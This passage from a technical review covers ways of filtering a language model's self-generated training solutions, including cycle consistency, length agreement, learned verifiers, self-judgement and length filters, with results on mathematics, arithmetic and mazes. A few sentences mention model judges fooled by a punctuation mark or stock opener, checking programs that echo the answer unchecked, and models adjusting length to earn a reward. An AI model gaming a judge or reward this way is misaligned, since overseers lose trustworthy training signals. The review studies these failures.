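3. *Correctness check.* The model works out its own solution for comparison and rejects answers that are wrong or incomplete.

The model repeats each stage five times, and the filter accepts a solution only if all 15 verdicts are positive. This takes 20 calls to the model, because each cycle-consistency check needs two. The first accepted solution to each question goes into the training set.

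Requiring unanimous verdicts can reject many correct solutions. If a correct solution has a 95% chance of passing each check and the verdicts are independent, it passes all 15 checks only 46% of the time. With eight correct solutions, there is a 99% chance that at least one passes all 15. Lee and Liang's results fit this pattern. When the model wrote only one solution per question, increasing the repetitions from three to five reduced the average gain on two mathematics contests from 3.6 to 1.5 points. With eight solutions, the same increase raised the gain from 4.1 to 8.4 points.

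The table gives results for Qwen3-4B on the two contests and on two sets of programming problems from LiveCodeBench.

| Training data | AIME 2026 | HMMT 2025 | LiveCodeBench v5 | LiveCodeBench v6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.3% | 39.3% | 45.1% | 37.5% |
| Unfiltered solutions | 62.3% | 41.0% | 43.0% | 36.4% |
| Solutions that passed a single correctness prompt five times | 64.7% | 43.7% | – | – |
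| Solutions that passed all three stages five times | 69.3% | 46.0% | 49.0% | 41.9% |

Training on filtered solutions improved results in both mathematics and programming, while training on unfiltered ones helped in mathematics but hurt in programming. The 16.7-point gain in mathematics given in the abstract is the sum of the gains on the two contests, and the average gain is 8.4 points. That average may be partly luck, since it dropped to 4.9 points when Lee and Liang trained on every accepted solution instead of the first one per question.

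The experiment also can't show whether recovering the question helped. The three-stage filter did better than the single correctness prompt, but it required 15 favourable verdicts instead of five. Testing the filter without its first stage would show this more directly. Lee and Liang don't report the yield or what fraction of the accepted solutions were correct.

The same checks also worked without training. When the model wrote up to eight solutions to each test problem and returned one that passed, it scored 68.0% on AIME and 45.3% on HMMT. This could take 168 calls per problem, while the trained model scored slightly higher with one call.

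### Agreement between long and short solutions

To teach models to reason more briefly, Du, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *S3-CoT*, had a model write solutions of different lengths and kept samples only if the final answers agreed across these versions. They compared the model's internal activations on prompts asking for long and short solutions and found a direction associated with length. They then varied the length by shifting the activations along this direction while the model wrote.

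Du and colleagues compared the kept answers with the gold labels for 6,838 GSM8K samples:

| Model | GSM8K test accuracy before training | Samples kept | Yield | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Think 4B | 96.0% | 6,468 | 94.6% | 99.71% |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | 93.3% | 5,655 | 82.7% | 99.88% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 93.3% | 4,564 | 66.7% | 99.91% |
| Llama 3 8B | 78.8% | 517 | 7.6% | 99.81% |

Only one of Llama's 517 accepted answers was wrong, but the filter must have discarded thousands of correct ones. If Llama was right on 79% of the samples, as on the test, T was about 10% and F was below 0.1%. Du and colleagues attribute the low yield to the model's weaker ability, but Qwen2.5's yield was almost nine times larger and its accuracy only about 15 points higher. The changes to Llama's activations may have caused many of the rejections, because strong changes can make a model produce repetitive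 text.

High precision on GSM8K is weak evidence of high precision on harder problems, because most of these models' GSM8K answers were already correct before filtering. On PRM12K, a harder set of mathematics problems, the filter kept 1,427 of 2,000 DeepSeek-R1 samples, of which 97.76% were correct. The 2.2% error rate among accepted samples was about 18 times that on GSM8K.

On medical exam questions, the filter kept 409 of 2,000 samples, and all 409 were correct. This is surprising, because the model answered only 38.7% of the test questions correctly. If the result holds up, changing the length exposed every mistake in the 2,000 samples, including any caused by missing medical knowledge.

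Training on the accepted samples worked almost as well as training on samples filtered with gold labels. Llama's average accuracy on four mathematics tests rose from 37.5% to 39.0% with the consistency filter and to 40.0% with gold labels. Its solutions became 20% and 25% shorter, respectively. Across the four models, accuracy was 0.4 to 1.3 points higher with gold labels than with the consistency filter. Wrong labels probably explain little of this gap, since the consistency filter accepted so few of them. The filter may instead have discarded difficult problems that were useful for training.

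### Programs and tests written separately

A model can also write both programs and tests for a task, so that each provides evidence about the other. The model writes several programs from the task description and, in a separate context, writes test inputs with the outputs it expects. Developers then run every program on every test and group together the programs that pass the same tests.

Since the programs and the tests may both be wrong, the filter favours groups that contain many programs and pass many tests. One simple score takes the programs that pass the same tests and multiplies the number of programs by the number of tests. Five programs that pass the same six tests score 30, while three programs that pass the same 14 tests score 42. A filter using this score keeps the three programs, although an ordinary vote among programs would favour the five.

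This check works only if the model writes the tests without seeing the programs. Otherwise it can copy a program's output as the expected answer, much as some of the checking programs in Liao and colleagues' experiment printed the proposed answer without checking it. The tests also need inputs on which correct and incorrect programs behave differently.

A model can misread a task in the same way when it writes programs and tests separately. Suppose the task is to return the longest word in a sentence, or the first such word if there is a tie. If the model overlooks the tie rule and picks the last such word in both its programs and its tests, they will agree on the wrong output.

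### Bad questions and bad answers

When a check fails, either the answer or the question may be at fault. An ambiguous question can get different but reasonable answers when it is paraphrased, so it makes sense to remove the question. But if a clear question gets one wrong solution, developers should remove only the solution, because another attempt may succeed. Lee and Liang's filter can do this because it judges each solution separately. Sick and colleagues' filter discards the question and answer together, which is less of a loss when the model can write another question.

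A model can give a stable answer to a flawed question. For example, the question "A car travels 60 km in its first hour. How far does it travel in three hours?" doesn't give the speed after the first hour, but a model may assume that it stays the same and answer 180 km every time. The model can make the same assumption in fresh attempts, answers to paraphrases and shorter solutions. Cycle consistency won't expose the error either, because the recovered question will match the original. Detecting it requires checking whether the question contains enough information to determine an answer.

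A wrong answer that comes from a misconception can also pass all of these checks. A model that treats 1 as a prime number will count nine primes below 20 instead of eight, however the question is worded. Its long and short solutions will both give nine, and the original question will be easy to reconstruct from either one.

A faulty paraphrase can hide a mistake or create one. The answer to "How many positive integers below 100 are divisible by 3 but not by 5?" is 27. Suppose the model overlooks "but not by 5" and answers 33. If it also leaves those words out of the paraphrase, it will get 33 again, and the wrong label will pass the paraphrase check. If the model instead answers the original question correctly, the same faulty paraphrase will make the filter reject a correct label. In Zhang and colleagues' exchange of votes, the paraphrase could make 33 the training label for the original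 question.

If a different model writes the paraphrase, the same oversight is less likely to affect both versions, but the two models may still share misconceptions. Sick and colleagues acknowledge that consistent errors pass their checks and suggest using tools or retrieved documents to verify answers.

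## Learned verifiers and models that judge their own answers

A learned verifier judges each solution separately, so, unlike a majority vote, it can reject the most common answer or accept one that appears only once. It can also judge a proof or an essay. Developers can train a verifier on solutions labelled right or wrong, or ask the model that wrote the solutions to judge them.

### Learning from right and wrong solutions

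An *outcome verifier* learns from a single label for each whole solution. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, built one for GSM8K, the set of grade-school problems that they introduced in the same paper. They started from GPT-3 models and worked in three steps:

1. They fine-tuned one model, the *generator*, on about 7,500 training problems with human-written solutions.
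2. The generator wrote 100 solutions to each of these problems, and an answer check labelled each solution right (z = 1) or wrong (z = 0).
3. They trained a second model, the verifier, to predict these labels.

The generator trained for only two epochs. With more training, its samples became too similar, and fewer problems got at least one correct answer in 100 attempts.

The verifier is a language model with one extra output, a score v after each token (a word or part of a word). Training minimizes (v − z)², where z is 1 if the solution's final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The best score under this rule is the probability that a solution with this beginning ends in the right answer, so the score should start near the generator's usual success rate and drop when the solution goes wrong. Every token in a solution has the same label, so the verifier has to learn to locate mistakes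 without labels that mark them. Cobbe and colleagues also trained it to predict the text of the human solutions, which made its scores more accurate.

A verifier that gave one score at the end of the solution learned faster at first than one that scored every token, but it soon overfitted. Scoring every token may have led the verifier to follow the reasoning instead of memorizing which final answers were right.

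For each test problem, the generator produced 100 solutions and the verifier picked the one it scored highest. With the full training set, a 6-billion-parameter generator paired with a verifier of the same size did slightly better than a fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter model that answered once. The verifier didn't help when the training set was small.

A large generator with a small verifier did much better than a small generator with a large verifier. Cobbe and colleagues took this as a sign that the verifier often relied on rough cues instead of checking solutions thoroughly. The verifier was also trained on labels that came from final answers, so it learned to accept some solutions with bad reasoning.

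### Labels for each step

A *step verifier* learns from a label for each step of the rationale. If a solution makes its first mistake in step four, steps one to three have positive labels and step four has a negative one. The verifier can then learn to detect an invalid step even when the final answer is correct.

People can write these labels, but that is slow. *V-STaR* (Hosseini, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) mentions an automatic alternative that estimates the quality of a step by having a model finish the solution many times from that point. If eight of ten continuations reach the gold label after step three, but only one of ten does after step four, step four probably contains a mistake. This method still requires a gold label, and it can give a bad step a good score if the model often recovers or reaches the right answer by luck.

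Developers must also combine the step scores into one score for the solution. Multiplying the step scores gives 0.60 for a ten-step solution with a score of 0.95 at every step, but 0.86 for a three-step solution with the same step scores. A fixed threshold would therefore reject more of the long solutions. Using the lowest step score avoids this, but a single misjudged step can cause a correct solution to be rejected.

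### V-STaR: using the wrong solutions too

STaR discards every solution that fails the answer check. V-STaR trains the generator on the correct solutions, as STaR does, and trains a verifier on both the correct and the wrong ones. In each of three rounds, the latest generator wrote 16 solutions per training problem. V-STaR added the correct ones to the generator's training set and all 16 to the verifier's. As the generator improved, its wrong solutions became harder to recognize.

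Hosseini and colleagues trained the verifier with *direct preference optimization*, or DPO, which learns from pairs of solutions to the same problem. A problem with four correct and 12 wrong solutions can supply 48 pairs. For a solution y to problem x, let V(y | x) be its probability under the verifier and G(y | x) its probability under the model from which the verifier's training started. Define

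r(y) = β log(V(y | x) / G(y | x))

where β controls how far the verifier may move from its starting point. For a correct solution y⁺ and a wrong one y⁻, the loss is

−log σ(r(y⁺) − r(y⁻))

where σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. With β = 1, suppose training has doubled the probability of the correct solution and halved that of the wrong one. Then σ is 0.8 and the loss is 0.22, down from 0.69 at the start. After training, the verifier ranks solutions by V(y | x).

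The experiments used LLaMA2 and CodeLLaMA models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. When the verifier chose among 64 solutions, V-STaR beat earlier self-training and verifier methods by 6 to 17 percentage points in mathematics and 4 to 12 points in programming. Some of that advantage came from the extra attempts, because the self-training methods answered only once. V-STaR also beat a one-round version with the same total number of training samples, so collecting new mistakes from better generators helped.

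These results are about choosing answers to test problems, but Hosseini and colleagues also tried the verifier as a training filter on MBPP, the set of basic Python exercises. The generator wrote 64 programs per exercise, and the filter kept the eight highest-scoring programs among those that passed the tests. After three rounds, this did not substantially improve on selecting programs without the verifier. They tried only one task, but the result suggests that a verifier adds little when a test already separates right answers from wrong ones.

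### Thresholds and best-of-n selection

A verifier's score can be used to filter solutions in two ways. A threshold keeps every solution that scores high enough, so a problem may contribute many solutions or none. *Best-of-n* selection keeps the highest-scoring of n solutions, even if all of them are bad. If a model solves a problem 5% of the time, eight independent attempts all fail 66% of the time, so best-of-eight produces a wrong label at least that often, even with a perfect verifier.

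Best-of-n has another weakness when the verifier is imperfect. Suppose 30% of a model's solutions to a problem are correct and score 0.9. Another 69.9% are wrong and score 0.2. The remaining 0.1% are wrong in a way that fools the verifier, and they score 0.99. The highest-scoring solution is correct if the sample contains at least one correct solution and none that fools the verifier:

0.999ⁿ − 0.699ⁿ

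| Solutions sampled (n) | Selected solution is correct |
|---|---|
| 1 | 30.0% |
| 5 | 82.8% |
| 20 | 97.9% |
| 100 | 90.5% |
| 400 | 67.0% |
| 1,000 | 36.8% |

At first, more samples make it more likely that at least one is correct. Once a correct sample is nearly certain, more samples mainly raise the chance of drawing a solution that fools the verifier. With the same verifier, a threshold of 0.8 would give 99.7% precision because it keeps all the correct solutions along with the rare bad ones, while a threshold of 0.95 would keep only the bad ones.

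Cobbe and colleagues found that the accuracy of their 6-billion-parameter models improved as the number of solutions per problem rose to 400, then declined. They attributed the decline to wrong solutions that the verifier scored highly. Voting among the highest-scoring solutions helped because one misjudged solution no longer decided the result. The best number of solutions to include in the vote was three to five out of 100, and about 30 out of 3,200.

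The turning point depends on the verifier. Hosseini and colleagues trained one using Cobbe and colleagues' approach, and on GSM8K it gained little from sampling more than four solutions per problem. They updated only a small set of added parameters, so this result may understate the older method. Accuracy with their DPO verifier levelled off at about 16 solutions, and the verifier's lead over majority voting began to shrink slightly after 64.

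Developers can look for the turning point on problems with gold labels. Hosseini and colleagues give a formula for doing so from one fixed set of N solutions. Rank them by score, starting at i = 0, and let αᵢ be 1 if solution i is correct and 0 if not. The chance that the highest-scoring of k randomly chosen solutions is correct is

Σ αᵢ C(N − i − 1, k − 1) / C(N, k), summed over i

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. For four solutions ranked wrong, right, right, wrong, the formula gives 50% for k = 1 and k = 2, 25% for k = 3 and 0% for k = 4.

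### The generation-verification gap

Without labelled solutions, developers can prompt the model to judge its own work. This can help only if the model recognizes correct solutions better than it writes them. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, call the resulting improvement the *generation-verification gap*. For a generator f and a verifier g, it is

gap(f, g) = J(f[w(g)]) − J(f)

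where J is average accuracy and f[w(g)] is the generator's output after g has filtered or reweighted it. When f and g are the same model, the gap measures how much a model gains by filtering its own answers.

For a filter that accepts or rejects solutions to one problem, the gap is precision minus p. With the formulas for precision and yield, this becomes

gap = p(1 − p)(T − F) / yield

The gap is zero if the model's solutions are all right or all wrong, because filtering then changes nothing. It is also zero if the model accepts right and wrong solutions equally often, and negative if it accepts wrong ones more often. With p = 0.30, T = 0.9 and F = 0.05, the gap is 58.5 percentage points.

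Song and colleagues filter each problem's solutions first and then average over problems, so keeping more solutions to easy problems doesn't by itself raise a filter's score. They also define a *relative gap*, which is each problem's gap divided by the largest possible improvement. In the example, the largest possible improvement is 70 points, so the relative gap is 84%. Computing either gap requires gold labels.

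The tested models came from the Qwen, Llama and Yi families and had not been trained to follow instructions. Each model wrote 128 solutions per problem and judged each one once. In one method, the score was the probability the model gave to the word "Correct". In others, the model reasoned first and then gave a verdict or a score from 1 to 10. Another method compared solutions in knockout tournaments.

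On the mathematics problems, the smallest models had no positive gap with nearly any method, even though they solved some of the problems. When models used reasoning and scored answers out of 10, the relative gap grew steadily with pretraining compute. The models gave their own answers 10 out of 10 more often than any other score.

The gap also depended on the task. On factual questions it was below one percentage point for every Qwen-2 model tested, although the largest answered 41% of them correctly. A model that doesn't know a fact usually can't recognize the correct answer either. Checking a completed sudoku grid is much easier than filling one in, and easy for a program, but it may still be hard for a language model. On 4-by-4 puzzles, Qwen-2 models with up to 7 billion parameters had a gap of about zero, while filtering raised the 72-billion-parameter model's share of correct solutions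 from 8.8% to 25.8%.

Combining methods often helped, because their errors tended to differ. For the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen-2 model, filtering by the probability of "Correct" gave a gap of 5.3 points, filtering by the score out of 10 gave 2.8, and keeping only the solutions that passed both gave 7.7. For the 72-billion-parameter model, combining all three prompted methods gave a gap of 3.7 points, compared with 2.5 for the best of them alone.

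Training on the filtered solutions closed most of the gap, which fell to nearly zero on GSM8K within two or three rounds for Qwen-1.5 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. The two smaller models improved more in the first round than the gap could explain, because fine-tuning also taught them the required answer format. Accuracy after training can therefore overstate how well a filter worked.

### Repeated judgements on logic puzzles

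*On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* compares self-judgement with gold labels more directly. Each person in its puzzles either always tells the truth or always lies, and the model has to work out which. In the basic method, a Gemma 3 model wrote eight solutions per puzzle and judged each one 16 times. With a threshold of 0.6, a solution became a positive example if it got at least ten favourable verdicts and a negative example if it got six or fewer. The researchers discarded the rest and used DPO to train the model to prefer the positive solutions.

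The models trained on puzzles with two or three people and were tested on puzzles with two to eight. The table gives each model's result at its best threshold. In the revision method, the model also criticized and rewrote its wrong solutions. Training then used the pairs in which the model judged the old version wrong and the new one right.

| Gemma 3 model | Before training | Repeated judgement | Judgement and revision | Gold labels |
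|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 7.8% | 8.4% | 7.8% | 12.5% |
| 4 billion | 31.0% | 40.7% | 42.2% | 46.6% |
| 12 billion | 47.5% | 51.1% | 52.8% | 53.6% |

The smallest model gained almost nothing, and at the three lower thresholds it got worse. When the largest model revised its solutions, it did nearly as well as it did when trained with gold labels. In a sample of 100 solutions from the 4-billion-parameter model, revising once corrected 27 wrong solutions but made 12 correct ones wrong.

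The 4-billion-parameter model gained almost ten points although it was a poor judge. Before training, it accepted 26 of 50 correct solutions and 21 of 50 wrong ones, so T was 52% and F was 42%. In this balanced sample, nearly half of the accepted solutions were wrong, so they would be a bad training set for ordinary fine-tuning. DPO also uses the rejected solutions. If accepted and rejected solutions are paired at random, the accepted one is right and the rejected one wrong in about 30% of pairs, and the reverse is true in about 20%. In the other half, both are right or both are wrong. The useful pairs outnumber the harmful ones by only three to two, but they push the model in a consistent direction.

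After training, the model accepted 31 of 50 correct solutions and 9 of 50 wrong ones. The ratio of these two acceptance rates (T/F) rose from 1.2 to 3.4, mostly because the model accepted fewer wrong solutions. The paper instead stresses how few correct solutions the models accept, which limits how many positive examples they can supply. With only 50 solutions of each kind, the exact rates are uncertain.

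Repeating a judgement corrected few mistakes. In a separate test with 60 questions, the 4-billion-parameter model's verdicts on puzzles were right 53% to 60% of the time, depending on the prompt. Taking the majority of three verdicts changed their accuracy by less than two percentage points. Higher thresholds made the labels more accurate by removing solutions on which the verdicts were split, but the highest thresholds left too little training data.

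Self-judgement mainly made the model more consistent on puzzles it could already sometimes solve. After three rounds of training, the 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy on a single attempt had risen from 31.0% to 44.1%, but the share of puzzles it solved at least once in 32 attempts had risen only from 78.0% to 78.8%.

### Training a model to judge itself

Prompting shows how well a model already judges its own answers, while Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained this ability directly in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*. They compared two kinds of reinforcement learning on the same mathematics problems, using Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. One rewarded the model for solving a problem, and the other rewarded it only for correctly judging whether its own solution was right.

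The judging data contained equal numbers of right and wrong solutions, so the model could not do well by always giving the same verdict. Chen and colleagues left out problems on which every attempt had failed because they expected little useful signal from those problems.

They then tested the models as judges of solutions written by a different model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B:

| Qwen2.5 model | Before training | Trained to solve | Trained to judge |
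|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% |
| 3 billion | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% |
| 7 billion | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% |

Training the two smaller models to solve problems did not make them better judges. Chen and colleagues conclude that improving generation does not bring a corresponding improvement in self-verification. The 7-billion-parameter model is an exception on this test, since training it to solve problems improved its judging almost as much as training it to judge did.

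Models trained to judge answers also solved problems about as well as models trained to solve them. Average accuracy on six mathematics tests was 21.7% after judging training and 20.2% after solving training for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, 29.5% and 28.5% for the 3-billion-parameter model, and 38.4% and 38.9% for the 7-billion-parameter model. The judging-trained models wrote shorter solutions. At 7 billion parameters, the judging-trained model used about a quarter as many tokens as the solving-trained one, but it scored 11.7% on AIME 2025, compared with 18.1%. Alternating between the two kinds of training gave the best averages for the 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter models, at 22.7% and 40.3%. For the 3-billion-parameter model it gave 29.4%, about the same as judging training alone.

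Chen and colleagues also added the smallest model's verdicts to a majority vote. Before the model was trained to judge answers, its verdicts made almost no difference on three tests and lowered accuracy by 3.6 points on a fourth. After training, they raised accuracy by 1.2 and 1.4 points on two tests, left one unchanged, and added 3.4 points on AIME 2025, which amounts to one extra problem out of 30.

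This method still needs an answer key, because the rewards for judging came from gold labels. It would help with unlabelled problems only if the trained judgement carried over to them.

### Judging problems harder than the training problems

Gold labels are easiest to get for easy problems, so developers would like to train a verifier on those and use it to filter answers to harder ones. In *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, Sun and colleagues (2024) trained verifiers on the easier levels of the MATH competition problems and found that the verifiers could usefully score solutions to the harder levels. But the harder problems came from the same collection, and a verifier may do worse when the kind of problem also changes.

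V-STaR offers some evidence that verifiers can help on datasets they weren't trained on. Its verifiers trained on GSM8K also helped on MATH, and those trained on MBPP helped on HumanEval. But the MATH test had only 150 problems, all from the lowest difficulty level. Chen and colleagues' trained judges could also assess another model's solutions, though they misjudged 30% to 38% of them.

The logic puzzles provide a stricter test. A 4-billion-parameter Gemma model first trained with gold labels on puzzles with two or three people, which brought its average accuracy to 46.6%. It then judged its own solutions to puzzles with four or five people and trained on the results. Its final accuracy was between 45.4% and 48.0%, depending on the threshold, compared with 53.3% when it trained with gold labels for the larger puzzles. The model's judgement was too weak to replace gold labels even on puzzles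 slightly larger than those it had first trained on. A verifier trained to judge solutions might have done better, since the first stage trained the model only to solve puzzles.

A judge's accuracy on familiar problems is a poor guide to its accuracy on the puzzles. The same Gemma model's verdicts were right 81% to 89% of the time on MATH, compared with 53% to 60% on the puzzles. Because the model solves about three quarters of MATH-500, even a judge that accepted every answer would score well on such problems. The 27-billion-parameter version judged 68% to 90% of the puzzle solutions correctly, depending on the prompt, and the prompt written specifically for these puzzles gave the lowest accuracy.

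Zhou, Xu and colleagues found that verifiers reject correct solutions more often on harder problems. The filter therefore loses correct samples on the problems where the model produces the fewest.

### What a model judge lets through

Wrong solutions are harder to catch when a stronger model writes them. Song and colleagues varied the generator and the verifier separately within the Llama-2 and Qwen-2 families, and found that the gap shrank as the generator became stronger and grew as the verifier became stronger. This agrees with Zhou, Xu and colleagues' results. A verifier that stays fixed while the generator improves will therefore probably become less useful each round.

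Updating both together doesn't solve the problem of shared errors. Suppose 60 of a model's 100 solutions are correct, 20 contain careless slips and 20 rest on a misconception. When the model judges them, it accepts 54 of the correct solutions, four with slips and 18 with the misconception. Precision is 71%, and 18 of the 22 wrong solutions it accepts rest on the misconception. Repeated judgement might remove the four with slips, which would raise precision to 75%. A judge from another model family that accepted the same 54 correct solutions and four slips, but rejected half of the 20 solutions with the misconception, would reach 79%. Lu and colleagues' comparison of self-judging with judging across model families is consistent with this.

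*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that some model judges accept replies that contain no answer, such as a punctuation mark or a stock opening phrase. Such replies may be rare in a model's ordinary output, in which case a filter applied once would let few of them through. Reinforcement learning against the same judge is riskier, because each accepted reply makes similar ones more likely, as happened with the trigger words in Egashira and colleagues' experiments.

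## Length and format filters, and a direct comparison on arithmetic and mazes

The filters that need the least computation test only the form of a solution. A short program can check whether a solution ends in an answer, how long it is and whether it repeats itself, without an answer key or another call to a model. Such a check raises precision only if wrong solutions fail it more often than correct ones do.

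### Rules for language-model output

When Chen and colleagues collected solutions for training a model to judge its own answers, they discarded any that were malformed, excessively long or without a unique final answer. Sick and colleagues removed questions that duplicated those from earlier rounds. The table lists rules like these and a few others that are just as easy to apply.

| Discard a solution if it | Problem the rule targets | Good material it also removes |
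|---|---|---|
| has no single final answer | Unfinished or undecided solutions | Correct answers in an unexpected format |
| stops at the token limit | Unfinished solutions | Most of the data on hard problems, if these need long solutions |
| repeats the same passage | Loops, where the model writes the same text over and over | Correct solutions that work through many similar cases |
| mixes languages | Text that readers can't follow | Correct answers to questions about translation |
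| nearly duplicates another solution | Training sets dominated by one solution | Common solutions, which are often the correct ones |
| is much longer than the others | Rambling and repeated failed attempts | Careful solutions that include checks |
| is not the shortest correct one | Padding | Correct solutions that show every step |

Length limits shift the training set towards easy problems. Suppose half of the solutions are for easy problems and half are for hard problems, and the token limit cuts off 2% of the solutions to easy problems and 40% of the solutions to hard problems. Removing the unfinished solutions lowers the hard problems' share from 50% to 38%.

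Removing near-duplicates can lower precision sharply. Suppose 70 of 100 solutions to a problem are correct and almost identical, while the other 30 each contain a different mistake. Keeping one solution from each group of near-duplicates leaves one correct solution and 30 wrong ones, so precision drops from 70% to 3%. Checking the answers or taking a vote before removing duplicates is safer.

Choosing the shortest correct solution requires an answer check, and it favours lucky guesses. If 10% of the accepted solutions are guesses with no working, and these are shorter than the rest, a set of eight accepted solutions contains at least one guess 57% of the time. Choosing the shortest would therefore raise the share of guesses from 10% to 57%. (Using length as a reward carries a further risk, because the model can change its length to earn the reward.)

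### Why answers to longer problems come out too short

Most of these rules penalize longer solutions. Lee and colleagues found that the opposite rule works on arithmetic, where many wrong answers are too short. They also tested several filters on the same tasks, so these filters are easier to compare than those in separate studies.

Their main model is a standard transformer, the kind of neural network behind current language models, with only 14 million parameters. They trained it from scratch on easy problems with known correct answers. Each round typically added 50,000 self-labelled problems slightly harder than the last round's, and half of the training examples came from this newest set. The model always wrote its most probable answer, and an answer counted as correct only if every character matched.

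When the model got longer sums wrong, it often left out digits, mostly near the end of the answer. In reverse addition, where the model writes the last digit first, the share of wrong answers that were too short grew over the rounds. In multiplication, where the model writes out intermediate steps, most wrong answers were too short, and these often lacked one or more steps.

A likely reason is that the model learns when to stop as well as what to write. If it has trained only on sums of numbers with up to 10 digits, none of its training answers has more than 11. At about that length, the model may assign a higher probability to ending the answer than to writing another digit. Lee and colleagues documented the pattern but did not test this explanation.

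They used the pattern to build a *relative length filter*. Let L be the length of the longest output in a batch and τ a fixed threshold. The filter discards every output shorter than

L − τ

Length filtering requires no gold labels, but the problems in a batch must have answers of similar length. Otherwise, the filter would discard correct answers that are short.

For example, the sum of two random 11-digit numbers has 12 digits about 60% of the time and 11 digits otherwise. If L is 12 and τ is 0, the filter discards every correct 11-digit sum. With τ = 2, the value Lee and colleagues used for addition, it keeps outputs of at least 10 digits, so it removes an answer only if at least three digits are missing from a 12-digit sum or two from an 11-digit sum. An answer with the right length but a wrong digit always passes.

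The filter can also go wrong because its cutoff depends on the longest output. If one output has 15 digits, the cutoff rises to 13 and every correct answer fails. If all the outputs stop at nine digits, they all pass. Lee and colleagues do not compare different thresholds for this filter, so it is unclear how much the choice of τ matters.

### Results with and without filters

| Task | Gold data up to | No filter | Best-tested filter |
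|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse addition | 16 digits | Nearly perfect up to 100 digits | Not needed |
| Copying or reversing a string | 10 digits | Perfect beyond 120 digits | Not needed |
| Forward addition | 10 digits | Declines after a few rounds | Length: above 98% up to 70 digits |
| Multiplication | 5 by 5 digits | 13.7% on 6 by 6 after seven rounds | Vote and length: nearly perfect up to 9 by 9 by round 31 |
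| Mazes with longer paths | 9 moves | Collapses | Vote: works up to about 30 moves |
| Mazes with more locations | 30 locations | Declines gradually | Vote: labels stay above 99.7% accurate |

Addition needed a filter only when the model wrote the digits in the usual order, called forward addition. The first digit it writes can then depend on carries from every later position. In reverse addition, the model writes the last digit of the sum first, so each new digit depends on two digits of the problem and a carry, however long the numbers are.

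The length filter removes only answers that are much too short, yet it kept forward addition working for 60 rounds. The main error that built up without a filter was therefore probably that the model ended its answers too early.

The 98% figure comes from random sums, which seldom contain long chains of carries. In 55555 + 44445, a carry passes through every position. Lee and colleagues built a separate test with many long carry chains and used it after ten rounds, when the models had trained on numbers of up to 19 digits. On sums with 20 carries in a row, the reverse-addition model was still nearly perfect, but the forward-addition model scored 80%. The length filter cannot catch a carry error that leaves the number of digits unchanged.

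A later paper, *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026), did not reproduce the large gain from the length filter. The same filter with the same threshold extended addition by at most one digit, even over 16 rounds that each added one digit to the problems. The initial models generalized very little beyond their training range, so they produced few correct labels on longer sums for the filter to keep.

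In the paper's own method, the model adds shorter blocks of digits, which it can already do, and a program joins the results into a label for a longer sum. The method reached 23 digits in eight rounds, with at least 97% accuracy at every length.

### Multiplication, where two filters work better than one

Lee and colleagues first trained the multiplication model on 5 million examples with numbers of up to five digits. Going straight to 6-by-6 problems worked badly, so they added one digit to one number at a time, starting with 6-by-1 and 1-by-6 problems, then 6-by-2 and 2-by-6, and so on up to 6-by-6.

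Each answer includes a running total and a partial product for every digit of the second number. In one of the paper's four-digit examples, a middle step is 17 characters long. The length filter for multiplication discarded outputs more than 10 characters shorter than the longest one, which is strict enough to catch a missing step of that size but doesn't catch a wrong digit within a step.

For the vote, Lee and colleagues trained five models with different random seeds and kept a label only if at least four of the five gave the same output. They measured the effect on 5-by-6 problems, using models trained only on gold data up to 5 by 5. The models were right 31% of the time on average, but 93.3% of the labels that passed the vote were correct. The filter multiplied the odds of correctness by about 31.

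These figures are for a harder jump than the models faced in the training runs. In those runs, the models labelled 5-by-6 problems only after several rounds of training on smaller problems with a six-digit number, so their labels were probably more accurate to begin with.

In long multiplication, a model can go wrong at many different digits, and the vote compares the whole output, including the intermediate steps, so wrong outputs are less likely to match. If five independent models were each right 31% of the time and all their wrong answers matched, only 6% of the labels with at least four votes would be correct.

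Lee and colleagues do not report what share of the labels each filter kept, but the accuracy figures imply that the vote discarded at least two thirds of the 5-by-6 labels, even if it kept every correct answer.

After seven rounds, both filters had improved on the unfiltered run, and voting had done better than the length filter. Combining them gave nearly perfect 6-by-6 multiplication. The combination probably helps because repeatedly skipping the same step can produce matching wrong answers, which pass the vote but are too short for the length filter. The vote catches scattered digit errors that leave the length unchanged.

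Lee and colleagues also tested which parts of the voting procedure mattered:

- *More data instead of a vote.* A single model labelled five times as many problems per round, with no filter. It did worse than a model with the usual amount of unfiltered data.
- *Shared self-labels.* Five models started from different seeds but then trained on the same self-labels. They did worse on problems beyond their training range than models that each trained on their own.
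- *A shared start.* Five models started from the same initial training run and then trained on separate self-labels. They did about as well as models that had been separate from the beginning.

Models trained on the same wrong labels can learn the same mistakes, which a vote can't remove. The third result suggests that developers may not need to repeat the initial training for every voter, but they still have to keep training several models, which takes about five times as much compute per round as training one.

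### Mazes: votes against a path checker

In the maze task, the model receives a list of connected locations and has to write the shortest path from start to finish. The mazes have no loops, so only one path connects any two locations without backtracking, which makes a proposed path easy to check.

Take one of the paper's examples. The start is 2, the finish is 19, and the correct path is 2, 97, 70, 73, 75, 19. There are also two dead ends, one from 70 to 59 and another from 75 to 30. A checker can test whether each move follows a real connection and whether the path ends in the right place:

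| Proposed path | All moves valid | Right finish |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 97, 70, 73, 75, 19 | Yes | Yes |
| 2, 97, 70, 19 | No | Yes |
| 2, 97, 70, 59 | Yes | No |
| 2, 97, 70, 73, 75, 30, 75, 19 | Yes | Yes |

The last path detours into a dead end but still passes both tests. Rejecting it would require a third test, for repeated locations. Lee and colleagues mention this test, but their checker applied only the first two, so it was slightly less strict than an exact check.

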